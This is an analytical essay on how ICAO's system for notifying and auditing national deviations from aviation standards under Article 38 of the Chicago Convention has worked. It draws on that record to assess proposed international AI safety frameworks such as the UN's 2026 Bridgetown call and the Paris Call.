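# National deviations from international AI safety standards, and what aviation's system of notification and audit teaches about them

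## The problem of flexible standards, and aviation's answer in outline

An international safety standard is a rule that governments agree on and that each carries out through its own law. Civil aviation has worked this way since the 1940s. The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention) created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, which adopts standards for pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic control. A country may depart from a standard, but it must notify ICAO of the difference. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited countries to check whether they can enforce their own rules.

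In 2026 governments are discussing common safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and aviation is often cited as a precedent. How useful that precedent is depends on whether ICAO's arrangement changed what countries did or only added paperwork.

Anyone who drafts an international standard has to decide how much deviation to allow. If the text allows none, a government that cannot comply, perhaps because it has too few inspectors or a different legal system, can stay out, or it can sign and quietly fall short. Both outcomes are bad for everybody else. In aviation, for example, that country's aircraft still land at foreign airports, and foreign controllers and passengers cannot know which rules its crews follow. If the text allows any deviation a government likes, nearly every country will sign, but the standard may bind nobody, because each government can do what it would have done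 anyway and still get credit for taking part.

Aviation's drafters chose a compromise that lets a state lawfully deviate from a standard if it discloses the deviation. The worry about any such compromise is that states will gradually stop disclosing, and the requirement will remain in the text but have no effect.

### What counts as hollowing out

"Hollowing out" is an easy charge to make and a hard one to test, because almost any exception can look like erosion to somebody who disliked it from the start. It becomes testable at the level of the single deviation. Four features matter:

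- **Undeclared.** The state departs from the standard and has not notified anyone. The test is to compare what the state declared with what outside inspectors find.
- **Central.** The deviation touches the standard's purpose. A state that prints a different symbol on its aeronautical charts has changed a detail; a state that licenses pilots without examining them has removed the reason for having a licensing standard.
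- **Permanent.** The deviation has no end date, and nobody reviews it. Dated records of notification and withdrawal would reveal this.
- **Costless.** The state bears no consequence: no closer scrutiny, no bad publicity, no lost access to markets. Here one has to look at what other governments, airlines and insurers did once they knew.

A standard loses its effect as more states hold deviations with these features, especially central deviations that are also undeclared or have no consequences for the state. One feature alone is rarely enough to do this. A nonstandard chart symbol could last for fifty years and harm no one, provided that foreign pilots know about it. Lack of declaration is the most troublesome of the four features, because outsiders cannot judge how central a hidden deviation is or how long it has lasted.

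This definition also rules out simply counting deviations as a measure, because a state whose rules are stricter than the international standard has a difference to notify, just as a laxer state does. A long list may therefore come from a careful regulator that has checked its rules line by line and requires more than ICAO does, while an empty list may come from a ministry that never compared its rules with the standard.

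States also have a reason to hide deviations if declaring one harms them and hiding one does not. A flexible standard can avoid this problem only if concealment harms a state more than disclosure, which requires someone to check for undeclared deviations.

### ICAO, its standards and how they reach an airline

ICAO has 193 member states, which meet in an Assembly, and a Council of 36 states that adopts two grades of rules. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a paper the Council presented to the Assembly in 2013, gives the official definitions. A Standard is a specification whose uniform application is "necessary for the safety or regularity of international air navigation". States "will conform" to it, and a state that finds this impossible must notify the Council. A Recommended Practice is a specification whose uniform application is merely "desirable",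 and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. Both grades may concern equipment, performance, personnel or procedures, and they differ only in how strongly states have committed themselves.

ICAO publishes the two grades together in 19 Annexes to the Chicago Convention, one for each subject. Annex 1 covers the licensing of flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff, Annex 8 the airworthiness of aircraft, and Annex 13 the investigation of accidents. The newest, Annex 19 on safety management, dates from 2013 and was the first addition in more than thirty years. ICAO says there are more than 12,000 Standards, Recommended Practices and related procedures. A state that wants to declare its differences fully therefore has to compare its own law and practice with thousands of provisions, and do it again for every amendment.

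A new provision takes about two years to adopt. *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, ICAO's history of its rulebook, describes the process. The idea may come from an accident investigation, a member state, the industry or the Assembly. A group of experts from states and industry drafts a text. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, reviews the draft and sends it to all states and to industry for comment. It then revises the draft and recommends it to the Council (other committees handle security, customs formalities and the environment). Once the Council adopts the provision, it takes effect unless a majority of member states registers disapproval. Each state must then either put it into practice or notify ICAO of the difference.

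An ICAO Standard reaches airlines only through national governments, because ICAO has no authority over airlines. When ICAO adopts a new Standard in Annex 1 on how pilots qualify, for example, a state's parliament or civil aviation authority has to write the requirement into national regulations. The authority then needs examiners who can test pilots against it, inspectors who can check the airlines' records, and legal power to ground a crew or suspend an operator. An airline changes whom it puts in the cockpit only after these steps. Any of them can fail. A state may never pass the regulation, or may pass an excellent one but have no inspectors.

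### Notification and audit

The duty to notify differences deals with the first of those breaks, the gap between the international Standard and what a state's own rules and practice require. Article 38 of the Convention obliges a state to notify ICAO immediately when its regulations or practices differ from a Standard. For Recommended Practices, ICAO only urges states to do the same. States now file mostly through an online system, the Electronic Filing of Differences (EFOD), which takes them through the Annexes provision by provision. Annex 15 also requires each state to print its significant differences in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the national handbook that foreign operators consult before they fly in. ICAO said in a 2013 paper that the purpose is to make sure everyone concerned knows where national rules depart from the international ones. A filing is therefore closer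 to a warning than to an admission of fault, which may explain why the drafters attached no penalty to an honest one. But the system relies on states to report their own differences, and in the same paper ICAO called the state of notification "far from satisfactory".

That judgement came from the second instrument, the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). ICAO's auditors examine the state rather than inspecting airlines or certifying aircraft. They check whether it has put into effect what ICAO calls the "critical elements" of a safety oversight system. There are eight, ranging from primary aviation legislation to the resolution of known safety problems. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, and the share that a state answers satisfactorily is its effective implementation score. If they find that a state is failing to control an immediate danger, ICAO can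 issue a public warning, called a significant safety concern. The audit thus covers the later links of the chain, the inspectors and the powers, and gives outsiders some check on whether a state's declarations are complete.

Together, the two instruments form a notify-and-audit design, in which states may deviate if they declare it, and outsiders check both the declaration and the practice. On paper, this answers the drafter's dilemma fairly well, because a weak or unusual state can join on day one with its exceptions listed but can't hide behind them indefinitely. However, the design doesn't guarantee that states will file honestly or that anyone will act on what the auditors find.

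### Why the question has reached AI

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking member states to develop, within a year, a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants it to include: shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation of advanced models; and support so that every country can implement it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries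 could learn from one another.

The proposal is deliberately soft. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation" but something on which countries can build their own AI safety infrastructure. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) also reports the UN's view that no single model can fit every country. The UN is therefore asking for a common foundation and expects countries to differ in what they build on it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that two months earlier Guterres had warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. Anyone who holds both positions needs a system that lets countries differ in ways others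 can verify, and ICAO's is supposed to do that.

Guterres himself drew the comparison with aviation when he spoke to the Security Council on 24 November. He named it, with medicine and nuclear energy, among the technologies that people trust because the world acted "to hold their makers to account", in the wording of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In aviation, though, national authorities hold aircraft makers and airlines to account, and ICAO's two instruments work on the states behind those authorities. Similar instruments for AI would therefore reach frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, only indirectly.

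In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack propose a body, modelled partly on ICAO, that would certify whether a country's regulation of AI meets international standards. Countries without a certificate would lose valuable trade. ICAO itself imposes no such penalty on a country for declaring a difference from its standards.

The other initiative of November 2026 shows how far governments still are from such a scheme. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments: a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, accountability for each actor according to its role, and shared reporting of incidents and early warnings.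 It sets no common risk limits, and although the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards, these are the standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If each authority sets its own standard, there is no common standard to deviate from, and so no deviation to declare. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but nobody has to record when a developer decides that it is not appropriate. By the definition above, this lets developers deviate without declaring it and without consequence. The Call also commits signatories to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them, which would at least make national practice easier to compare.

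Support for the Call has grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November. By the Bridgetown summit, allAfrica reported, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the Call's principles. But Stanciuc found that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories.

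No binding international AI safety standard with a register of deviations exists. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway, Finland and some twenty other signatories invited UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By 20 November 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues. AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That may be right, but it is also a reason to consider flexible designs, since a reluctant power gives up less by joining a standard that allows declared exceptions than one that allows none. The risk is that it joins and then declares exceptions to every requirement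 that would change what it does.

### What the evidence can show

Aviation offers several decades of evidence on whether that risk comes true, but no single kind of evidence is enough. The treaty and the Annexes set out what a state may declare and what it still owes afterwards, but they don't show whether states follow these rules. The filing records show how many provisions states have answered and what they admitted to, but a missing entry can mean either full compliance or neglect. Audit scores help here because they come from outsiders and go back years. However, they measure a state's oversight system, and a government can improve its paperwork faster than its inspections.

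Accident data come closest to measuring what passengers care about. But fatal accidents are rare, and rich countries tend to have both better regulators and newer aircraft, so a link between high audit scores and few accidents would not prove that audits improve safety. Cases in which a bad audit result led to restrictions on a country's airlines offer evidence on whether deviation has consequences and whether governments change course in response. These cases are few, and the countries involved are not a random sample. States also deviate from international rules on banking, money laundering and disease control, and outsiders assess them there too, so comparing these fields with aviation can help show whether aviation is a special case.

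There is less evidence for AI, and it is of a different kind. No binding international standard is in force, so there are no filings to count and no audit scores to compare with outcomes. The evidence consists of national and regional law, proposals, and some experience of outsiders trying to audit AI developers. It can show whether states would have anything definite to declare and whether an inspector could tell if a declaration was true. Any conclusion about how governments would behave under such a scheme has to rely on the comparison with aviation, because nobody has built one yet.

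## What the treaty lets a state declare, and what it still owes

The *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* itself requires states to notify ICAO of differences. ICAO added the audits more than fifty years later without amending the treaty, so a state's legal obligations still depend mainly on the 1944 articles.

### How a standard takes effect

Under Article 37, each state undertakes to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules, wherever uniformity would help air navigation. States do not undertake in that article to comply with whatever ICAO adopts. The article also directs ICAO to adopt standards on eleven subjects, from airworthiness to log books, and on any other matter of safety, regularity or efficiency that seems appropriate. The Council has read that last clause broadly. *Aviation Safety and ICAO* (Huang, 2009), a doctoral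 thesis by a lawyer who worked at ICAO, recounts how Egypt's representative questioned the Council's competence to adopt an Annex on dangerous goods in 1981. The Council adopted the Annex, even though the treaty reserves to each state the right to regulate such cargo.

Under Article 90, two thirds of the Council (currently 24 of its 36 members) must vote for a standard. The standard then becomes effective within three months of being sent to the member states, or later if the Council chooses. A majority of member states (currently 97) can block it by objecting before then. Huang found that states had never blocked a standard, and thinks it would be close to impossible to collect so many objections in a few months. A state with a serious complaint raises it earlier, while ICAO is still consulting on the draft.

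Those 24 votes are about an eighth of ICAO's membership. When the treaty came into force in 1947, it had 26 parties and the Council had 21 seats, so a two-thirds majority was 14 states, more than half of the members. Small expert panels now also do much of the drafting, and Huang observes that developing countries struggle to get people onto them and have less technical support for those they do send. A state can therefore face a standard that it had no part in writing and could not stop. Article 38 protects such a state by allowing it to depart from the standard on its own.

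### The grounds for a difference

Article 38 covers three situations. A state may find it impracticable to comply with a standard in all respects. It may find it impracticable to bring its rules or practices fully into line with a standard that ICAO has amended. Or it may deem it necessary to adopt rules or practices that differ from the standard "in any particular respect". Even a rich state with plenty of inspectors can use this last ground, simply because it prefers its own rule.

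A state must give notice of a deviation immediately. For an amendment, it has 60 days from adoption either to give notice or to indicate what it proposes to do, so it may have to declare its position before the amendment takes effect. ICAO acknowledged in its 2013 paper to the Assembly that states find this very difficult when amendments come in quick succession, and more so when a change involves money or industry.

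The Council, in turn, must immediately tell all other states how the national practice differs from the standard. ICAO has not always done so. In the same paper, it reported that some of its printed lists of differences had appeared 8 to 45 months after an amendment became applicable. These delays averaged 22 months, too long for the lists to be of much use to a foreign airline.

Article 38 does not require a state to give reasons for a difference or obtain anybody's approval. It sets no end date, does not limit the number of differences, and does not rank standards by importance. Lack of declaration is therefore the only harmful feature of a deviation that Article 38 prohibits. A state may declare a difference that defeats the purpose of a standard and keep it indefinitely.

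The duty is also more demanding because it covers practices as well as regulations. A state that has copied an Annex into its law word for word but has no inspectors to apply it must notify a difference. A government lawyer can find gaps in regulations by comparing two texts, but to report a gap in practice, the government has to know that its own law is not working and be willing to tell 192 other governments.

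The scope of the duty is less clear than the text suggests. Article 38 refers to any international "standard or procedure", but ICAO does not apply it to the Procedures for Air Navigation Services, which are detailed operating procedures that the Council approves by simple majority. ICAO reasons that these procedures lack the status of Standards. States must still publish significant differences from them in their national handbooks.

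A difference can also arise from legal form alone. A Standard in Annex 18, on dangerous goods, requires states to take steps to comply with a separate document, the Technical Instructions. ICAO's technical commission estimated that about a tenth of these instructions would change each year, too fast for the usual amendment procedure, which takes 18 to 24 months. The United States objected that its own law required it to issue such rules as domestic regulations, so it could not promise to follow every detail of an outside document. It asked the Council to make the provision a Recommended Practice, lost, and filed a difference. According to Huang, it was still the only state to have done so in January 2007. The United States filed because it would not let ICAO update American law automatically, so the filing is not evidence of how safely American airlines carry dangerous goods. A state that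 accepts the Instructions as a whole but departs from one detail reports only a "variation", under a separate, lighter procedure.

### Does a standard bind anyone?

Lawyers have disagreed about whether the Annexes bind states since the conference that produced the treaty. Edward Warner, presenting the technical committee's report in Chicago, told delegates that the Annexes had "no compulsory force" and that any state could adopt regulations to suit its own needs. He reasoned that the Annexes could not be compulsory because the treaty identified no particular Annex and set no limit on what the Council might add later. Article 54 fits this reading, since the Council designates its standards as Annexes only "for convenience", which suggests that they are not part of the treaty. But Warner was talking about whether a state must adopt ICAO's rules. His statement does not weaken the duty to report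 a departure from them, which the treaty itself imposes in mandatory language.

Thomas Buergenthal, in a 1969 book on ICAO's law-making, went further than Warner. He argued that a state must comply with a standard only if it finds this practicable. The state has to judge in good faith, but it can always find some practical reason not to comply, so realistically it has no obligation. In a review of the book, *Law-Making in the International Civil Aviation Organization, by Thomas Buergenthal*, Partan (1970) reports that Buergenthal saw this as the "real genius" of the system. ICAO had built a sophisticated code with little opposition because members could decline any part of it, and a state that had trouble with a standard could discuss it with ICAO without a confrontation.

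The verbs in Article 38 support Buergenthal. The state itself "finds" compliance impracticable or "deems" a different rule necessary, and the treaty doesn't assign anyone to review that judgement. However, the state is free only to choose whether to comply. If it doesn't, it must notify ICAO, even if it considers notification impracticable. Where the drafters wanted a duty to depend on a state's own view of what it could manage, they wrote that in. Article 28, for instance, requires a state to provide airports and navigation services only "so far as it may find practicable". The duty to notify has no such qualification.

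In 1995 Assad Kotaite, then president of the ICAO Council, called the system "watertight" because a state must either comply with a standard or file a difference. That is close to what the treaty says, but many states had not met their duty to notify. Kotaite knew this, since Huang cites the same article as evidence of it. Michael Milde, a former director of ICAO's legal bureau, compared the implementation of standards to the emperor's new clothes. The treaty's drafters had closed every legal gap but had not appointed anyone to look for missing declarations.

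Huang argues that compliance is the general rule and a difference the exception. The argument draws on the treaty as a whole, including its stated aim of safe and orderly development, the uniformity clause in Article 37, and the references in Article 90 to standards becoming "effective" and "coming into force", which would be odd words for mere advice. Apart from war or a declared national emergency, which Article 89 covers, filing a difference is the only legitimate way to decline a standard. Most of this is persuasive, since there would be little reason to require formal notice from states that depart from standards if those standards bound nobody.

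But "exception" suggests something rare or narrow, and the treaty does not require differences to be either. A state could file differences to half of all Standards and remain within its rights. Huang nearly concedes this in remarking that a Standard to which half the members have filed differences is no more effective than a Recommended Practice that more than half have written into their law. It therefore seems more accurate to say that a standard binds a state by default, but the state can remove the obligation by giving notice.

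### What silence means

If standards bind by default, silence has legal consequences. As Huang puts it, "silence means consent". A Standard applies to every state that has not opted out, while a Recommended Practice applies only to a state that has accepted it. Article 38 does not state this, but it follows fairly directly from the duty to give notice. Other governments are entitled to assume that a state that has filed nothing complies with the standard.

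According to GlobalSpec's abstract of an ICAO manual, more than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences from ICAO standards. Many governments may therefore have nominally consented to standards that they had never compared with their own rules.

A state that departs from a standard without telling anyone acts unlawfully on any reading that takes the words of Article 38 seriously, whether or not the standard itself is binding. For Kotaite and Huang, the state has broken both the standard and the duty to notify. Even if Buergenthal is right that the standard imposes nothing on an unwilling state, that state has still broken Article 38 by failing to notify.

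### Have audits changed the legal position?

Huang thinks that audits have begun to narrow a state's freedom to judge for itself. Once a government has let an ICAO team examine its laws and records, it can hardly interpret "practicable" as freely as before. In 2007 the Assembly also added a request that a state unable to comply should give ICAO its reasons. Huang sees this as a sign that the burden is shifting to the states that deviate, although the request uses the word "should" and lets each state decide what its justification contains.

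ICAO's audits have a limited legal basis. In 1997 and 1998 several governments resisted them. France thought audits would change the relationship between ICAO and its members so much that the treaty would need amending. Ten Council members, including Australia, Canada, Egypt and India, argued in a joint paper that the treaty gives ICAO no executive role in ensuring compliance, and that states are explicitly responsible for filing differences. An amendment would have taken at least 15 years to gather enough ratifications. ICAO instead used an Assembly resolution, followed by a separate memorandum of understanding with each state. The resolution calls for audits only with the state's consent.

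Huang replies that this consent has become a formality. By 2009 no state was on record as refusing an audit, and one that did would have risked being shunned by the others. On this view, custom has made the audits mandatory. Custom may well oblige states to admit auditors, but it does not follow that auditors can overrule a government's claims. An auditor can establish that a state has departed from a standard without declaring it. The treaty gives the auditor no power to reject the state's claim that compliance is impracticable. The audits have made it riskier for a state to leave a deviation undeclared, but its right to deviate openly has not changed since 1944.

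### The price of falling short

A state meets its duty under Article 38 by filing a difference, but this does not oblige other states to accept its airworthiness certificates and crew licences. Under Article 33, they must recognise these documents only if the requirements behind them are "equal to or above" ICAO's minimum standards. A state therefore loses its claim to recognition if its rules are weaker than those standards, but not if they are stricter.

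Articles 39 and 40 attach the same consequence to the individual aircraft or pilot. Suppose a state licenses pilots after fewer flying hours than Annex 1 requires, and has properly filed the difference. Under Article 39, each licence must carry an endorsement listing every respect in which its holder falls short of the standard. Under Article 40, a pilot with an endorsed licence may not fly internationally without the permission of each state whose territory the flight enters, but needs no such permission for domestic flights. The same rules apply to an aircraft that did not meet an airworthiness standard when it was certified.

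The treaty also allows for transition. Article 42 exempts people licensed no later than one year after the first adoption of a standard for their profession, but the exemption ends after five years. Article 41 exempts aircraft types whose prototype went to the authorities for certification within three years of a new airworthiness standard, and sets no final date. The five-year limit is unusual in this part of the treaty because it gives a deviation an expiry date.

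The three articles impose consequences only for differences that concern aircraft or licensed people, not for differences in air traffic control, airport design or accident investigation. A state that declares its crash investigations substandard can still demand that other states recognise its pilots' licences.

The other weakness is that the state that fell short of the standard must write the endorsement itself. Under Article 16, foreign officials may inspect an aircraft's papers when it lands, but they cannot tell from a clean licence that the examination behind it was a sham. A government that endorses its licences exposes its crews to refusal abroad, while one that omits the endorsement avoids this unless somebody finds out.

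Article 54 should correct this, since the Council must report any infraction of the treaty to all states and inform the Assembly if the offender fails to act within a reasonable time. Yet Huang found no Council decision explicitly based on the reporting clause. In 2005 the Council agreed on a procedure for using it, but reserved it for severe and persistent failures of oversight, such as a state that registers far more large aircraft than it can supervise and advertises the service for a fee. Even then, ICAO offers help first, and the Council makes a recommendation before it reports the state. An ordinary failure to file a difference would fall far below that threshold.

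Article 87 of the treaty contains a harsher sanction. If the Council decides that an airline is not complying with the treaty and the decision becomes final, every member state must close its airspace to that airline. Huang reports that the Council had never used this power. Partan's account of Buergenthal's research suggests this was because the Council preferred to conciliate the disputes members brought to it rather than judge them. The bans that airlines have faced came from individual governments and the European Union.

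### Are there standards from which no state may deviate?

Huang argues that the right to file differences does not extend to every standard. Huang's example is a provision of Annex 17, on security, that requires each state to keep unauthorised weapons and explosives off aircraft in international service. Huang considers it inconceivable that a state would file a difference and then let armed passengers board flights to other countries. If one did, many governments would ban its aircraft. Huang concludes that some standards may have become customary law, or fundamental norms that protect the whole aviation community, so that states could no longer opt out of them even though they are still formally Standards.

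The example is convincing. Declaring an intention to let bombs on board would not make anybody safer. The main defence of a flexible system is that foreigners can adjust once they know about a deviation, and this defence fails if the only possible adjustment is to refuse the flight.

The argument has little support in the treaty's text, however. Article 38 applies to "any" international standard, and no article exempts any class of standards from it. The ban that Huang predicts would show that filing a difference can be ruinous for a state, not that the difference would be invalid. Huang also discusses the standard on strengthened cockpit doors that ICAO introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and accepts that any state may file a difference from it, though that state's aircraft may then have trouble entering other countries. Both provisions protect passengers from attack. Huang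 offers no test that would explain why a state may opt out of one and not the other, and the treaty gives no institution the task of deciding which standards allow differences.

Huang could answer that customary law binds a state independently of the treaty, so a notice under Article 38 would cancel only the treaty obligation. This reply is fair where a custom exists, but someone would have to prove the custom for each standard from what governments do and what they believe the law requires. Huang rejects the broader claim that the general duty to comply with ICAO standards is a peremptory norm (a rule that states cannot set aside even by agreement), because Article 38 allows states to opt out.

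ICAO's approach is milder. The resolution the Council put to the Assembly in 2013 would have ICAO monitor differences and encourage states to eliminate those that are important for safety. This at least separates the deviations that matter more from the rest. But as Huang notes of earlier resolutions with the same wording, nobody had defined "important", and encouraging states to eliminate differences does not remove their right to deviate.

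The drafters made some rules fixed. Under Article 12, the rules of flight over the high seas "shall be those established under this Convention", which Partan treats as a mandatory exception to an otherwise voluntary system. The exception exists because no government controls that airspace and aircraft from many countries share it. Article 12 does not specify which rules it covers, so the Council has done so, and by Partan's account it has made only modest use of the power. States also cannot file differences from the treaty's own articles, because Article 38 allows differences only from standards. A state can file a difference about how it tests an aircraft's airworthiness, but not about Article 31's requirement that every aircraft flying internationally have a certificate.

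The legal case for core standards is therefore stronger as advice to drafters than as a description of the Chicago Convention. If governments want some AI safety standards to allow no deviation, they would do better to identify those standards in the founding agreement, or give a body the power to do so, than to hope that custom will eventually establish which ones they are.

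## What states have declared, and what they have left out

Article 38 lets a state declare almost any difference, but the state first has to find the difference by comparing its national rules and practice with ICAO's text. Many of the gaps in the record arose because nobody made that comparison.

### From a provision to an entry

The *Procedures Manual for CAR-11 on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2023), which Oman's Civil Aviation Authority adapted from ICAO's manual on the subject, describes this work in detail. Oman puts a designated official in charge of each Annex. When ICAO adopts an amendment, it sends a letter to every state, and the official has three months to compare the new text with Omani regulations and practice. A difference exists if Oman has copied the Standard into its regulations but applies it only in part, if it follows the Standard in practice but has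 no regulation requiring this, or if it has neither put the Standard into regulation nor followed it in practice.

ICAO usually adopts amendments in March, applies them from November, and asks states to report any differences a month before that. That gives them about seven months to report, far longer than the 60 days in Article 38.

The official then chooses one of three categories:

- **Category A** is for national rules that are stricter than ICAO's or add an obligation. In the manual's example, the imaginary state of Utopia wants flight plans for international flights at least 30 minutes before departure, while ICAO asks only that they arrive before departure.
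- **Category B** is for rules that differ in character, or that reach the same objective by other means. One state issues its forecasts for low-level flights every three hours by day and once at night, instead of every six hours.
- **Category C** is for rules that are less protective than ICAO's, and for Standards that a state has implemented only partly or not at all. The example is a state that identifies and publishes its prohibited airspace exactly as ICAO requires but has not yet written the duty into its regulations.

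The last example shows how broad category C is. It covers both a state that does everything ICAO asks but has no regulation requiring it and a state that does nothing. Each state also chooses its own category, and because Article 38 doesn't require approval for a difference, nobody else has to agree with the choice.

In EFOD, the official finds the provision, selects the category, cites the national regulation, describes the difference, and gives the reasons for it and any date by which the state intends to comply. A national coordinator checks the entry and submits it to ICAO. If a provision concerns something the state does not do, such as designing aircraft, the official marks it "not applicable".

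The form has one more box, for "significant" differences, which matter for the safety of air navigation and which crews need to take into account. These therefore also go into the national handbook required by Annex 15. Oman amends its handbook twice a year, so a crew that relies on it may wait months to learn of a change.

Under paragraph 3.2.2.4 of Annex 2, ICAO's rules of the air, an aircraft that overtakes another passes it on the right. Portugal's list of differences from ICAO standards notes that EU law lets one sailplane (a glider) pass another by turning "to the right or to the left". A visiting glider pilot who reads the list knows that a glider behind may pass on either side. Portugal gives no reason or end date, and hardly needs to, because the difference is harmless once other pilots know about it. The drafters of Article 38 presumably had this kind of deviation in mind.

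### Why differences went unreported

For its 2013 paper to the Assembly, ICAO studied why so many states fell short in reporting their differences. It reviewed its own documents on differences, states' entries in EFOD, and audit results. ICAO was partly at fault because its documents did not explain clearly or consistently what counted as a difference, or as a significant one. Publication delays, which averaged 22 months in some instances, may also have discouraged states from reporting at all, since a government has little reason to hurry if ICAO will take that long to publish its notice. As more states did file, ICAO found that it lacked the staff to translate and publish everything on time.

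The audits showed that most of the states that had failed in their duty had no effective process for identifying and notifying differences, so no particular official had the job of looking for them. ICAO also reported that 52% of audited states had no formal training programmes and plans for their staff. That figure covers training in general, including technical, legal and administrative work, so it is evidence that many authorities were short of skills but does not measure how many could not file a difference.

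In *Development of Guidance Material for the Identification and Notification of Differences* (2013), a paper for the same Assembly, Venezuela complained that the explanatory note attached to ICAO's letters was not practical enough to show officials how to report correctly. It also found the move to electronic filing incomplete. ICAO had introduced EFOD partly so that states would not have to report the same facts twice, once under the treaty and once for the audits. Yet its letters still told states to use the paper form, EFOD did not cover the Annexes on security and on border formalities, and some of the officials concerned had no access to the system.

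Frequent amendments make all of this harder, because a state can acquire a difference without changing its own rules. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)74* (2021) describes an amendment, adopted by ICAO's Council in March 2020, that requires operators in general aviation (broadly, private flying) to get specific approval to use electronic flight bags, the tablets and similar devices that replace paper charts and manuals. EU law did not require that approval, so every member state had a new difference to notify. The European Commission has staff who watch for such amendments, and it proposed a common response. A ministry with three aviation lawyers and no procedure could easily miss the same amendment, and the state would then be in breach of Article 38 without anyone having decided to deviate.

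Some Standards are also hard to compare with national law. ICAO noted a trend towards performance-based Standards, which set a result and let each state decide how to achieve it. An official could easily check national law against a Standard that required cockpit recorders to store 25 hours of sound. But if a Standard required airlines to keep crew fatigue at an acceptable level, two countries could set very different limits on working hours and both claim to comply. Translation makes the comparison harder, because many governments work in languages that ICAO does not use.

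ICAO attributed states' failure to file differences almost entirely to administrative causes. It acknowledged that aviation may rank below health, education and poverty on a government's agenda, and that filing may rank below licensing and inspection within an aviation authority. But the study gives no estimate of how many states knew about a difference and chose not to declare it. There is one hint that fear played a part. ICAO proposed to make verified information on differences more widely available, and in the same sentence proposed "a means to prevent misuse of such information". Governments would probably not have needed that reassurance unless some expected others to use their declarations against them.

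### The figures for 2022 to 2024

ICAO publishes its audit results in three-year reports. The latest, *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, covers January 2022 to December 2024 and has three figures on differences. The figures count different things, though they look related.

| What ICAO measured | Share | Which states it counted |
|---|---|---|
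| Has an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO | Over 60% | Audited states |
| Has difficulty identifying significant differences and publishing them in the national handbook | 80% | "States", with no further definition |
| Used EFOD | 43% | "States", counting only use in 2022–2024 |

The share of states without an effective system was once more than 70% and is now below 40%, though the two figures may not cover the same group of states. ICAO calls the gain since the previous three-year period "slight". States need a system in order to file, but having one does not ensure that they do. ICAO found that some states had sound procedures but did not carry them out, because they had too few qualified people or the steps were too vague.

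The 80% figure is more worrying because it concerns the list that pilots use. If both percentages refer to the same states, at least 40% of states have an effective system for telling ICAO about their differences but still struggle to tell flight crews. ICAO explains that identifying the significant differences takes a more thorough evaluation. An official can see that two texts differ without knowing whether the difference matters to a pilot landing an aircraft.

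The 43% figure appears in the report's chapter on airworthiness, where ICAO presents it as part of a positive trend. It would exclude a state that filed on paper, or one that completed its entries in 2021 and then left them alone, so it does not mean that 57% of states failed to declare their differences. But states also use EFOD to declare compliance, and ICAO amends its Annexes often enough that a conscientious state would rarely go three years without something to update. Unless paper filing is still very common, many states' entries must be out of date.

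Some of the audit findings are also old. By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 states at least once, but only 159 of them had received any visit or check since the programme took its current form about a decade earlier. The percentages for the other 28 may be based on findings from before then.

The same report suggests that new undeclared differences are still building up. A third of states have trouble amending their aviation laws and regulations in time to match changes in the Annexes. Some states have adopted regulations from elsewhere, which gives them a good text quickly, but 35% of those states have no full process for keeping it up to date. They may start with hardly any differences and accumulate dozens within a few years.

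European authorities also still find the work difficult. In July 2025 the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which brings together the continent's aviation authorities, held a workshop on filing differences from Annex 9, which covers border formalities. Officials from 15 states discussed how to track differences across the many agencies involved and how to build "evidence trails for use during ICAO audits" (ECAC, 2025). Their interest in audit evidence suggests that these states file partly because they expect auditors to check.

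### Temporary differences during COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, hundreds of differences arose within weeks. Travel restrictions kept pilots from their medical examinations and proficiency checks, so governments extended the validity of licences and certificates. ICAO's presentation *COVID-19 Contingency Related Differences (CCRD)* (May 2020) explains that a pilot whose medical certificate had been extended past ICAO's limit would have legally needed permission from every country on the route, and governments would have had to negotiate those permissions bilaterally.

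ICAO responded with a special section of EFOD where a state could enter its temporary differences and also indicate which relaxations it would accept from others. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, ICAO told states to record any change to licensing or certification that fell below the minimum in an Annex, such as a change to the two proficiency checks that an airline pilot must pass each year. The version of the register that ICAO (2020) printed on 5 May runs to 102 pages, with columns for the rationale, the conditions and safeguards attached to each relaxation, and the state's position on other states' differences. The first entry is Argentina's, which concerns the provision that lets a licensing authority extend a medical assessment by up to 45 days.

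The EU coordinated its members' filings without making them uniform. The Council of the European Union (2020), where member governments' ministers meet, approved a common form, and each state filled in the exemptions it had granted.

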